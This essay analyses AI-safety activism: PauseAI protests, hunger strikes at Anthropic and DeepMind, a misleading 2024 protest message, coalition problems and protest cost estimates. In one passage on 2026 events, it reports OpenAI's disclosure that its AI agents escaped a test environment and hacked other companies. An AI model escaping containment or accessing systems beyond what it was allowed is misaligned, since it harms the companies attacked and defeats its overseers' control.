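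Google thus revealed, for one model, much of what the protesters had asked it to state for every model. It did so when answering a journalist who had an exclusive on a letter from 60 parliamentarians, so the letter probably mattered more than the June protest, although both belonged to the same campaign. There is no sign that Google accepted PauseAI's definition of deployment or its demand for a timetable, or that it stopped working with the Institute. It might have become less friendly towards outside researchers in ways that will never become public, but its visible conduct does not support the fear that protest would harden its position.

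### Hunger strikes at the labs thought more careful

Joseph Miller told TIME that PauseAI had picked Google because its AI lab was nearby. Other companies had worse records. xAI, for example, had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. If protests do reduce labs' cooperation, they should reduce it most at the labs that cooperate most. Two months after the DeepMind protest, Guido Reichstadter chose to protest at Anthropic, which many on the forums considered the most careful lab.

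Reichstadter stopped eating on 1 September 2025 and gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. He demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to help halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives (San Francisco Standard, *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end*, 2025). Michaël Trazzi began fasting outside Google DeepMind a few days later. Remmelt (2025) posted Trazzi's statement of support for Reichstadter on LessWrong in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies agreed to do the same.

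A few hours before starting his own hunger strike, Trazzi had defended Reichstadter's choice on LessWrong. He agreed that Anthropic was more safety-conscious and that, at first glance, it made more sense to protest outside the most reckless lab. But Stop AI had already got into trouble at OpenAI, whose security staff would probably have removed a hunger striker sooner. More of Anthropic's employees cared about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would cause more debate there. Trazzi believed that such employees and Amazon, an investor, had been the two main sources of pressure on Anthropic over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Amodei had also spoken publicly about the risks and would look inconsistent if he treated the striker badly. Trazzi therefore thought a meeting with the leadership was more likely at Anthropic, and that strikes could spread to other labs later.

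Trazzi expected protest to get results at a lab concerned about safety, whereas opponents of protest see that concern as a reason to spare the lab. Both may be partly right, since people who share the protesters' fears are easier to persuade but may also feel more hurt by the accusation. Labs might also learn that expressing concern about safety publicly attracts protesters, which would give them a reason to keep quiet about it.

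Mikhail Samin, a LessWrong user who had talked to Reichstadter before the strike, admired the strikers' courage but asked them to stop. He argued that a hunger strike needs a target that will either give in or look like a villain for refusing, and that no AI company would stop its work because a few outsiders were fasting. Trazzi answered that this objection applied more to Reichstadter's strike than to the one in London, where the demand was reasonable and nobody had called Hassabis a villain. Samin replied that a hunger strike presents its target as a villain regardless of what the striker says.

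They also disagreed about how useful a promise from Hassabis would be. Samin thought that the other companies would almost certainly never agree to stop without orders from the US government, and suggested asking DeepMind to call for government action instead. Another reader thought this made the demand clever, because DeepMind could agree while giving up almost nothing, and the campaign would gain a great deal of publicity.

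On the EA Forum, a reader of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* thought the fast had no chance of coercing Anthropic and was unlikely to attract attention outside the movement. The reader reported the post to the moderators to avoid encouraging others to copy the fast. Another person, though unsure about hunger strikes, replied that effective altruists were far too quick to conclude that such tactics don't work. The reply had seven votes for agreement and none against.

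Anthropic had not publicly responded after two weeks. Futurism reported that Reichstadter's fast lasted 30 days. Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after fainting, while Denys Sheremet, who had joined the London strike, carried on.

The effect on DeepMind's staff is harder to judge. During the strike, a LessWrong reader relayed Trazzi's report of talks with two sympathetic employees and with David Silver, a leading researcher there, who was vaguely sympathetic, which was more than the reader had expected. Samin doubted that this would change anything, because some people at DeepMind already thought a catastrophe very likely and worked there anyway. In January, Trazzi (2026) again claimed support from employees in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*. By the time of the London march in February, Hassabis had said he would support a pause in principle, which is close to what Trazzi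 had asked for. But Trazzi had thought the request reasonable because of what Hassabis had already said about safety, so Hassabis may well have said this without the strike.

### Careers

Many forum readers wanted to work at a lab or in government, and some feared that protesting would count against them. There appears to be no documented case of a lab or government rejecting someone for attending a lawful protest about AI. That is weak reassurance, because employers seldom tell applicants why they rejected them, and people who badly want a job at a lab are the least likely to protest.

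The EA Forum user who promoted the July 2026 march thought it unrealistic that someone would lose a job because a background check revealed they had attended a protest. The user made an exception for people whose influence depends on one particular job, if they have strong reason to think the employer would reject them. The user acknowledged that current employees run some risk of being photographed and getting into trouble with human resources. California's labour code partly protects employees' political activity, but other terms of employment might weaken that protection. The user suggested going with colleagues, because ten employees at a march are harder to single out than one.

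The clearest career harm on record came from inflammatory remarks and blockades, not from standing on a pavement with a placard. John Sherman lost a post at the Center for AI Safety because of inflammatory remarks, and members of Stop AI have been arrested for blockades, which could show up in a background check.

### What the labs and their staff did in 2026

Transformer reported that in February 2026 Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI's global organisation, told marchers outside Google DeepMind in London that people with many different concerns had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down". If such protests made the labs more resistant, their staff should have become less willing to discuss slowing down, but within months many of them were discussing it in public.

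On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that soon had more than 1,100 signatures. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing such work. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

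The employees who signed the letter asked for much less than the protesters wanted. They did not call on any company to slow down immediately. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the policy specialist Peter Wildeford as saying that those he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Employees also took little risk by signing a letter that their own chief executive or chief scientist had signed. The letter is therefore better evidence of the labs' public positions than of their employees' courage.

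Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every leading lab, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. This was still not a pause, since training and technical progress would continue. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

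These events are strong evidence against the prediction that pressure would make OpenAI side with development and refuse to discuss caution. They are much weaker evidence against the more modest worry that protests reduce cooperation somewhat, because without the protests the letter might have come sooner or had more signatures. The protests may also have been too small to affect the labs either way.

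They are also poor evidence that protest worked. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because OpenAI had revealed in July that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies. He did not give protest as a reason. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman felt the breach "viscerally" and that OpenAI paused its model training because of it. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported that Anthropic had already said in June, before the breach, that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause.

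Commercial interest may have played a part too. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and the leading company has less to fear from a rule that slows everyone. Pressure from employees may also have contributed. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the essay came days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety concerns. Protesters who hoped to embolden worried staff might see this as the kind of internal pressure they wanted, but the report doesn't connect the resignation to a protest.

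Executives rarely credit demonstrators, so Amodei's silence about them doesn't prove they had no influence. But he did discuss their main demand, writing that pausing or slowing AI had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. On that view, the people who picketed the labs in 2023 were asking for the wrong thing at the time, though Amodei was now asking for something similar.

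## Whether slogans and coalitions damage careful reasoning

Some rationalists would dislike protests as a way of changing minds even if protests influenced the labs. A reader who strongly downvoted *TOMORROW* in October 2023 called protest a "symmetric weapon", one that works as well for a false cause as for a true one. The reader argued that protests lock people into positions and encourage a tribal mindset, and that anyone persuaded by a message simple enough to fit on a poster is persuaded for the wrong reasons. The reader added that people with a background in AI safety had better uses for their time.

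### Protest as a symmetric weapon

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a march wins over 10% of onlookers whether its cause is sound or not. If sound and unsound causes are equally common, half of the people won over by marches will support a sound one. If careful arguments instead win over 12% of their audience for a sound cause and 8% for an unsound one, that share rises to 60%. Rationalists hope that small advantages like this add up over many arguments.

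Protests are probably not perfectly symmetric between true and false causes. Marching takes time, and people who look into a cause and decide it is unfounded are more likely to stay home. But onlookers can't see how many of the marchers have looked into it, so a crowd is weak evidence that its slogans are true.

A protest is better evidence of how many people are worried about AI than of whether AI is dangerous. A supporter of the October protest wrote that, according to some polls, most people already agreed with the demonstrators, and that the event would help these people find out that others agreed too. Learning that many others share the fear gives someone who already fears AI a good reason to write to a politician. The objection that protests damage careful reasoning is therefore weaker against protests that show how many people are worried than against those meant to convince people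 that AI is dangerous. The San Francisco crowd came mostly from the organisers' own circles, so it did little to show how the public felt.

Part of the objection is a value judgement. Someone who thinks it wrong to change minds with anything except reasons would object even if protests won a global treaty. The organisers could answer that their opponents were already using symmetric weapons, since the announcement blamed lobbying by AI companies for the weakness of draft laws. That may justify responding in kind, but it doesn't make slogans better arguments.

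The claims about lock-in and tribal feeling are predictions about what protest does to protesters. The reader imagined people discovering that it would be much better to speed AI up, which the reader didn't think especially improbable, and finding that their movement had too much momentum to change course. PauseAI would certainly struggle to reverse a demand that is in its name, but a lab would also struggle if it discovered that it should stop building AI. Any public commitment makes it harder to change course, and the reader offered no evidence that protest does this more than a career or an investment does.

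### Whether activism needs too much confidence

Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, went to the Meta protest with a sign that said only "Careful Now". He wasn't sure what else he could fit on a sign and fully endorse. The following month, in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, he, Elmore and jacobjacob discussed his doubt that anyone could be confident enough for activism. Miles said it felt "almost dishonest" to yell for a policy when he thought there was at least a 20% chance it would make things worse.

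A policy with an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of doing harm can still be worth supporting, because on average it does good unless the possible harm is more than four times as large as the possible benefit. Miles had difficulty with yelling a slogan, since a chant can't convey the 20% doubt. The three of them briefly considered adding "but not sure" to the slogan "Pause AI", and mostly agreed that this would waste words.

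Elmore argued that a short slogan is less specific than a longer message but no less correct. "Pause AI" leaves out how to pause and for how long, but she thought it pointed in the right direction. In her view, people who heard it would mostly take away that AI is dangerous and that there is an alternative to building it.

Elmore was right that a vaguer claim can be safer, since a prediction of rain this week is more likely to be correct than a prediction of rain on Tuesday. But a short slogan can also go further than what the person holding it believes, and two people with the same sign can disagree about what it means. Miles worried that people would take "Pause AI" to include narrow systems that could save lives, and he thought most AI had been good so far. Elmore replied that she did mean to pause development and deployment, because developers should have to prove that AI is safe.

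Readers of the dialogue disagreed about whether the benefits of a simple message outweighed its drawbacks. One warned that a dumbed-down message would lose the support of machine-learning engineers, and that politicians would respond to it with shallow gestures. Another thought exceptions were dangerous because a company could pass off a very capable system as a "narrow" one.

Miles also feared that persuading others could distort the persuader's own thinking. He compared careful reasoning to making computer chips in a filtered laboratory, and politics to mud wrestling. People might choose a phrasing because it persuades, forget why they chose it, and come to believe the distorted version. He doubted that anyone could reliably keep the two sets of habits apart. Elmore thought people could switch between them, and that rationalists were often paranoid about a single lapse. She also denied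 drifting towards whatever was easiest or most fun, since organising protests had been hard and her own community's resistance had made it harder.

By the end, Miles still didn't want to be an activist, but he wanted somebody to do it. He had moved towards thinking that rationalists' reluctance to seriously consider advocacy was a failure of rationality, though he wasn't fully convinced.

### Ngo's two futures for AI safety

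Richard Ngo, who had criticised the wording of the Meta protest, also worried about what activism would do to the community as a whole. In 2023 he sketched two futures for it. In one, the AI safety community comes to know more than any other about the newest models. Talented researchers seek it out, and when the public demands regulation, many competent people are ready to make it work.

In the other future, AI safety becomes more like environmentalism, reaching more people but alienating many experts. Some members despair, and some oppose useful safety research much as environmentalists have opposed nuclear power. The resulting regulations have many gaps because the movement cares more about making a statement than about the details. Ngo admitted to exaggerating both futures and thought that public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable, but he wanted advocates to consider how it affects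 the community's culture.

One reader countered that the experts might make steady progress that comes too late, and draw talented people into the race to build AI. The campaigners, meanwhile, might build a broad coalition and win national laws and international cooperation, as well as huge sums for research, as environmentalists did for clean energy. Ngo agreed that climate activists had been good at raising money for renewables, but thought alignment research was much harder to accelerate, partly because funding was less of a bottleneck. His reply answers the point about money better than the point about laws, which could give researchers more time.

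Another reader accepted that a movement could deteriorate, but guessed that environmentalism had taken at least five years to do so. If powerful AI arrived sooner than that, the damage might come too late to matter.

The evidence so far is mixed. Elmore later said that she could not be friends with people who worked at an AI lab, which is close to the hostility Ngo feared. But the open letter that AI company employees published in July 2026 suggests that activism had not made slowing AI development a taboo subject among experts.

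Where people work can bias their beliefs, as activism can. Ngo added a note about working at OpenAI after another user suggested it. That user recalled becoming much more positive about advertising after joining Google, and slowly more cynical again after leaving.

### Whether moderates reason better

*An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025) explained in more detail how activism might make people's beliefs worse. Shlegeris works outside the AI companies and tries to persuade them to adopt fairly cheap safety measures. The staff he talks to know the subject, so they notice when he bluffs and challenge weak arguments. He can often learn from them, and he can see whether a company does what he asks. People who campaign for radical change mostly address politicians and the public, who know much less. He thought many of these campaigners were under little pressure to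 be well informed or to match their confidence to their track record, and some seemed to him sloppy and too fond of slogans.

He did not conclude that moderates were right about strategy, and he thought working inside an AI company had its own substantial risks. He wrote the post in under an hour.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that moderates had made terrible forecasts. He cited work associated with Open Philanthropy, including a report that put the median date for artificial general intelligence around 2050. He thought people had settled on such numbers because they sounded reasonable to their friends. Readers corrected a detail in his account of a second report, and he accepted the correction. Some still thought the first report looked reasonable. One reader pointed out that he was criticising moderate beliefs, whereas Shlegeris was defending moderate tactics. A couple of forecasts also can't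 show whether moderates or radicals are more often wrong.

A more damaging reply compared Shlegeris to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. It is easier to learn which cheap measures a company will accept than how to change the way the world governs AI. Moderates may get better feedback because they have chosen an easier question, and physicists would get better feedback than moderates for the same reason.

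Feedback from lab staff can also mislead. One reader said that anyone trying to persuade the staff will learn to rely on assumptions they already accept, and may start to share their blind spots. Another thought that friendship makes it harder to see someone's work as harmful. A third replied that moderates mainly deal with the companies' safety researchers, who generally aren't doing anything bad.

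Protesters can get some of the same checks if they look for them. One reader imagined someone who joins a PauseAI protest with an uncontroversial sign but still cares what well-informed supporters of Anthropic think, and tries to describe their position as well as those supporters could. If this is right, Shlegeris's advantage depends more on whom people argue with than on whether they protest. Nobody in the discussion had data on how many protesters seek out such critics.

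### The February 2024 message

The best-documented case of a protest message going wrong is the demonstration at OpenAI in February 2024. Elmore had planned a general protest, and she made ending the company's work with the Pentagon its specific demand only after OpenAI removed the ban on military use from its usage policy, which sets the rules for people who use its public services.

The first version of the announcement said that OpenAI had changed its charter, the document that sets out its mission. This was a much more serious accusation, and it was false. Elmore said she had quoted the charter in an early draft and then started using the word for both documents. When she discovered the mistake, she told the protesters, spent hours tracking down copies of it, and added a correction to the announcement. She also said that hearing her own mistaken wording had partly convinced her that OpenAI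 had done something more serious. Miles had described this danger four months earlier, although Elmore's wording was an accident rather than an attempt to persuade.

Samin (2024), in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, accepted that the charter error was honest but objected to the corrected message. OpenAI had announced work on open-source cybersecurity with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and was discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. Its policy still forbade people to use its services to develop weapons. Samin, who attended the protest, argued that the old policy would not have prevented a separate contract with the military. The corrected message left all this out and accused OpenAI of revising its ethical boundaries "out of convenience". Three participants told him the next day that they were surprised to learn what the work involved.

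The correction reached the press. JobsNHire's *OpenAI Deleted Ban on Military Use of GPT* (2024) referred to the usage policy rather than the charter, but it also repeated the line about ethical boundaries.

A commenter called Jason found the announcement significantly misleading and thought a newcomer who later learned the facts would probably stop listening to the group. Jason took no position on whether anyone had meant to deceive. Another commenter, Habryka, had skipped the protest because of its message. Habryka pointed out that terms of service are mostly promises users make to a company, so OpenAI had not broken a commitment by changing them.

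Elmore replied that she hadn't expected readers to assume the work involved weapons, because she and the people who had checked her drafts knew the subject too well to see it as a newcomer would. She regarded even harmless military work as a "foot in the door", but had limited space to explain. She conceded she should have removed the language that implied hypocrisy, and said she had been rushing to fix the original error. But she found the accusation of deception hurtful and unjustified.

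Samin and Elmore also disagreed about whether she had known that people without the context might think OpenAI was helping with military offensives. Samin said he had warned her of this on 31 January. Elmore said she had found his criticisms confusing, but thought she had understood his main point and disagreed with it. He offered to show their messages to a third party, but the public exchange doesn't settle what she understood.

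In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, another commenter noted that deception normally requires intent, while someone can mislead people by accident. The evidence supports calling the 2024 announcement misleading rather than deceptive. Elmore reasonably feared that what OpenAI was doing then would lead to more military work, and by July 2026 other groups were protesting about its work with the US military. But the announcement still didn't fairly describe what the company was doing at the time.

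Samin proposed a useful test of honesty, which is whether people become more likely to attend a protest as they learn more about the situation. His housemate lost interest after a short conversation about the Pentagon work, so the specific message failed the test. The three surprised participants said they would happily have attended a general protest about OpenAI's recklessness, so Elmore's original plan would probably have passed. A message that passes is also less of a symmetric weapon, because it would lose support if the facts were against it.

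Jason, who writes legal briefs, suggested showing drafts to people outside the field. Organisers could also ask whether their opponents have a true one-sentence reply that would make readers feel misled. OpenAI had one, since it could say it was working on cybersecurity. Jason warned that people who think both sides are spinning the facts will usually do nothing, which helps whichever side has more power.

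### Allies with other complaints

Habryka also worried that organisers would use attendance at pause protests as evidence of support for unrelated demands. The February 2026 march in London raised the same problem on a larger scale, because PauseAI UK shared it with Pull the Plug, which focuses on present harms.

One marcher feared extinction but was otherwise optimistic about AI. The marcher thought complaints about monopolies and nuclear-powered data centres had drowned out the main message, and refused to join a chant that insulted "techbros". A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the bigger crowd was worth slightly diluting the message, and that worries about losing control of society to AI could lead people to worry about extinction. According to another attendee, members of PauseAI UK later argued at length over the word "techbro", and those against the word seemed to win.

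The official demand for a pause in principle survived, but the reasons for it multiplied. Miles had warned in the dialogue with Elmore that adding reasons can weaken a case. If advocates make three arguments, their opponents can answer only the weakest and appear to have won.

Coalitions also make it tempting to overstate agreement. PauseAI later wrote that, at an assembly after the march, people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord." One attendee disagreed, saying that each table had only listed its concerns and that the groups had chosen the demand beforehand. The marcher who disliked the chants also remembered a long list, with extinction at the top.

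PauseAI's Australian branch has a similar mix of members. One of its founding directors estimated that about half of those who joined were much less interested in extinction than in other complaints. In response, the branch keeps its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction. This may prevent its demands from drifting, but it also means the branch speaks for many people about something that isn't their main concern.

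In 2023 there were so few activists that each group had to cover a wide range of opinion. Miles hoped instead for an openly anti-technology group that he could argue with, separate from the people whose claims he agreed with. Britain moved some way towards this in late 2026, when PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug held separate marches with different demands.

### Whether others will capture the movement

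Another argument, which a LessWrong user relayed from a private group chat in 2026, is that protesters may gather political will only for someone else to use it. Experienced political operators tend to take over large, loosely organised support, and they may want something quite different from the people who built it. The user's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US government created to protect the public from railway companies, but which they may have used to suppress competition.

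AI companies could form a body to regulate themselves and win it a say over which research is allowed. They could then block their rivals and continue their own work by calling it safety research.

The user who relayed the argument still favoured campaigning for a global halt. One reply was that even a captured regulator might be better than an open race, because somebody would be able to stop. The user answered that capture could entrench the most dangerous companies or leave China alone in the lead. The argument applies to regulation won by lobbyists as well as by protesters, though the user thought private negotiations were somewhat better protected.

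PauseAI's representatives took the danger seriously and hoped to guard against it with a clear demand, carefully drafted policy and well-trained local organisers. One Australian director gave a small-scale example of this working. When the director proposed ethical investment guidelines for AI companies, a member with experience of climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could use them as cover, as they had with greenwashing.

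Elmore's preference for broad messages has a drawback. "Pause AI" can unite people who disagree about almost everything else, but it doesn't rule out an exemption for a company that calls its work safety research. Supporters who didn't know the details of the treaty they wanted wouldn't notice if they were given a different one.

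## The case that public pressure was neglected and needed

In 2023 hardly anyone was building a public movement for caution about AI, and Holly Elmore argued in an EA Forum essay that year that this was a missed opportunity. Most people already favoured caution, but politicians saw little sign that their voters cared, and nearly all the people who feared AI most were doing research or quietly seeking influence in government. Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, made a similar case on the forum in the spring of 2024.

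### A public that already wanted caution

Elmore's evidence was a series of polls of American adults. In the week after an open letter called for a six-month pause in March 2023, YouGov found that between 58% and 61% supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51% support. In an August poll, 82% wanted AI development to go slowly and deliberately, and the same share did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

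These numbers show which way people leaned but not how much they cared. In one survey from the period, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue, but equally few named Medicare or Social Security, which politicians are notoriously afraid to cut. The question is therefore a poor measure of how strongly people feel.

Elmore thought campaigning could turn this loose agreement into something a politician would notice. Letters, calls and protests would make voting for cautious laws look politically safe and would help officials resist industry lobbyists. Campaigners would convey what the public wanted the laws to achieve, and specialists could work out the details. She also expected pressure to help people who worked with the labs. If the pressure were strong enough, she wrote, the companies "might be begging" outside testers to evaluate their models, just to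 make it stop.

Her model was animal advocacy, where she had worked before. The Humane League, a charity that wins welfare pledges from food companies, also holds protests, and more radical groups break into farms at night to film the animals. Companies are more willing to sign a pledge when the alternative is worse. This fits the experiments on radical flanks, although those measured public opinion of moderate groups rather than companies' decisions.

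Later figures support her claim that opinion alone achieves little. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 EA Forum post by a technology entrepreneur, 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real powers, yet the government's AI bill has stalled. The post cites a study of nearly 1,800 policy questions in the United States, which found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did, while those of organised interests and elites had far more. The post argues that lobbying money works best while an issue is technical and obscure, and loses some of its value once voters raise it at public meetings and elections.

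That is a good argument for organising, but marching is only one way to organise. The post also reports that a three-person team at ControlAI, another campaign group, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Their endorsements gave ministers a visible sign of support without a march.

### Miller's backup plan

Miller thought GPT-5, which OpenAI was probably starting to train, was very unlikely to end the world, but he worried more about GPT-6. Few people in AI governance were trying to stop GPT-6 from being built, and few alignment researchers expected to have reliable safeguards ready before its training began. Mass protest was his backup plan. It didn't require new ideas, as technical research did, or permission, as work inside governments did. Protest did not stop GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released.

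He also thought AI protesters had an easier task than most other protesters. Climate campaigners ask people to change how they heat their homes and travel, whereas a pause would take away nothing that people already have. He believed hardly anyone outside the industry and government was strongly attached to building more advanced AI. He accepted that people might lose a great deal if a pause delayed the benefits of AI, but didn't expect many to get upset about it.

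He may be right about that. Most Americans now use AI, but someone can like today's chatbot without wanting a more powerful one. At the London march that February, several people told Transformer that most uses of AI were frivolous, such as making memes. Marchers are not typical of the public, though. The people who care about future systems also include investors, executives and ministers, who have much more influence than the average voter.

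To show what organised people can do, Miller quoted a legislator who once made a rude joke to a sugar lobbyist. For the next five weeks, the legislator got calls from mayors and from constituents who made pumps, boxes and other parts for the industry. Miller wanted AI campaigners to act like the sugar lobby. But the callers were defending their own jobs and towns, and each of them had a lot to lose from one decision. An AI company's employees and suppliers are in a similar position. People who fear extinction share the danger with everyone else, which usually makes a group harder to organise.

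### Neglectedness and the obvious objection to it

Effective altruists often compare problems by their scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem, tractability is how much of it extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little money and work it already receives. A common way to combine them is to multiply three quantities:

- the good done by solving 1% of the problem
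- the percentage of the problem that people would solve if resources rose by 1%
- the percentage by which one more dollar raises resources

The more donors already spend on a cause, the smaller the percentage by which an extra dollar raises its budget. If, hypothetically, they spend $100 million a year on technical research and $1 million on protest, the percentage increase from an extra dollar is 100 times as large for protest as for research. Protest would then be the better use of that dollar unless it were less than a hundredth as tractable. Elmore used this kind of reasoning when she wrote that advocacy would be worthwhile even if it worked only a little of the time.

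The objection to the neglectedness argument is that people may neglect a method because it fails. Hardly anyone uses astrology to try to prevent an AI catastrophe, for example, and that is no reason to start. If donors have looked at protest and concluded that it doesn't work, their low spending is evidence that protest would achieve very little.

Elmore's explanation for why nobody was organising was partly historical. She argued that until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most politicians and voters regarded AI risk as science fiction, so only private persuasion had any chance, and the field had attracted technical people who preferred research anyway. The dates support her, since PauseAI held its first protests about six months after ChatGPT's release, which left almost no time for anyone to try public campaigning and fail. Low spending in 2023 was therefore weak evidence that protest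 was futile. Continued low spending was somewhat better evidence, because funders had had more time to consider the method and still declined, although Elmore later blamed one funder's loyalty to Anthropic, an accusation she didn't substantiate. She also complained that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the small crowds as a reason to dismiss a pause.

A commenter on Miller's essay disputed the tractability of activism. The commenter thought it had worked best against simple and widespread political oppression, and doubted its record on complicated technical subjects. The commenter said environmentalists had won huge shifts in opinion and policy, but some had hurt their own cause by fighting nuclear power. Effective altruism and the RAND Corporation analysts who shaped nuclear strategy had both gained a striking amount of influence with almost no street protest.

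Elmore had her own list of successes: the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the American prohibition of alcohol. She admitted that causation is hard to prove and that a movement can win something undesirable. Both lists consist of examples that people remembered because they suited the argument, so neither shows how often a new campaign on a technical subject succeeds.

### What one protest cost

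Figures that Elmore and one attendee gave in the comments on *TOMORROW* can be used to estimate the cost of the October 2023 protest in San Francisco. At $100 an hour, two hours of 35 people's time was worth $7,000, and organising cost another $2,000, for a total of $9,000. If 2,500 passers-by noticed, the middle of the attendee's estimate, the protest cost about $3.60 per passer-by. Across the attendee's ranges for protesters and passers-by, that cost runs from $2.67 to $5.

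The value of the protesters' time makes the most difference. The attendee had found protesting more tiring than average work, and thought each hour of it probably displaced more than an hour of other work. Another person replied that weekend hours are only about half as valuable as the first 40 in a working week. This person also thought the day may have been a gain for people who would otherwise have been socialising, because it had been "kind of a fun adventure" that they would have paid to join. Elmore suspected that she was the only person the protest had seriously kept from other things.

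| Value of an hour of a protester's time | Total cost | Cost per passer-by who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because people enjoyed the day as much as the alternative | $2,000 | $0.80 |
| $50, because weekend hours are less productive | $5,500 | $2.20 |
| $100 | $9,000 | $3.60 |
| $150, because each hour displaces an hour and a half of work | $12,500 | $5.00 |

The attendee was right that organisers must take volunteers' time into account, but how much that time matters depends on what each volunteer would have done instead. The field loses research time if an alignment researcher skips an afternoon of work to protest, but not if an accountant skips an afternoon at the beach. Most of the San Francisco crowd came from the organisers' own circles, so this protest probably displaced more useful work per person than one that drew strangers. Miller disagreed that researchers should leave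 protesting to others. He wrote that the main skill required was a willingness to do something weird for a serious reason, and that with such small crowds, one extra person for a couple of hours every few months made a large difference.

These prices don't measure the protest's effect. The attendee reported that perhaps a quarter of the groups walking past took a leaflet and that an occasional driver honked in support, but had no idea what this achieved. If one in 100 of the people who noticed the protest later wrote to a politician because of it, each letter cost $360, or $3,600 if only one in 1,000 did. The price per person reached also counts any passers-by who came away thinking the protesters were foolish.

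Counting only passers-by may also miss most of the audience. Elmore said that most people would hear the message afterwards, through shared videos and pictures. If 100,000 people had watched a clip, the cost per viewer would have been nine cents, though a few seconds of video probably affects people even less than seeing the protest in person. The attendee thought the protests were valuable mostly because they might grow into something much larger.

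### Whether small protests lead to large ones

Miller compared judging protest by its first tiny crowds to judging AI by its current models. But the comparison assumes that protests will grow, which is what it is meant to show, and most small movements stay small. In a LessWrong discussion in early 2025, a PauseAI organiser put the argument more strongly, calling small protests "the only way to get to big protests".

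A reader who had campaigned for internet freedom and against a new railway station in Germany remembered protests that were quite big from the start, grew for about a month and then shrank. They followed heavy media coverage and online discussion rather than months of small pickets. The reader thought that a movement that hadn't grown for many months probably wouldn't start to, in which case there was little point in having begun early. PauseAI's protests in San Francisco had stayed at 25 to 40 people, although the organiser pointed out that the group now had more locations and better infrastructure.

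The organiser replied that large one-off protests, such as the Women's March in the United States, depend on earlier organising by other people. Another commenter added that the railway protesters could build on decades of environmental campaigning in southern Germany. The same commenter said that Germany's existing movement helped to bring huge crowds onto the streets after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, while the news led to almost no protest in many other countries. On this view, a small group's job is to have members, contacts and a clear demand ready when an event suddenly makes people care, and it needn't grow steadily before then. Miller had similarly expected a moment when people realised that AI threatened their jobs, and wanted PauseAI to be prepared for it.

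Events in Britain in late 2026 look most like this last account, since PauseAI UK was there to take in September's surge of sign-ups and call the November march. It could have done neither if it had given up in 2024. But the London march of February 2026 is evidence against this account, because Pull the Plug, a new group without PauseAI's years of small protests, brought roughly as many people as PauseAI did. Most of the marchers in San Francisco that March had not been to earlier protests either. Having an organisation ready seems to help, but there is little sign that each picket must be slightly larger than the last, or that the early ones were indispensable.

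### Earlier campaigns against technologies

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked for historical evidence that protest can hold back a technology. Harrison thought electricity and the printing press, which eventually spread everywhere, were poor guides to whether AI will do the same, because individual tinkerers developed them without multinational companies or an arms race behind them. Better comparisons would involve powerful commercial or military interests, and opponents who feared a catastrophe.

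For each case, Harrison estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the probability of the outcome. "Protest" here includes open letters and other public advocacy.

| Outcome | Estimated contribution of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar British experiment | 10–30 |
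| Specific British emissions targets in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Europe's halt on approving genetically modified crops in the late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Ronald Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

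The estimates are rough guesses. Harrison spent two to four hours on each case, had taken part in AI protests, and asked readers with more expertise to correct mistakes. One of them, Jobst Heitzig, found a flaw in the measure. Harrison had originally subtracted the probability of the outcome without protest from 100%. If a ban had a 40% chance without protest and a 70% chance with it, and the ban happened, the original method would credit protest with 60 points when it added only 30. Harrison corrected the definition, but the ranges still depend on one person's judgement of what would have happened otherwise.

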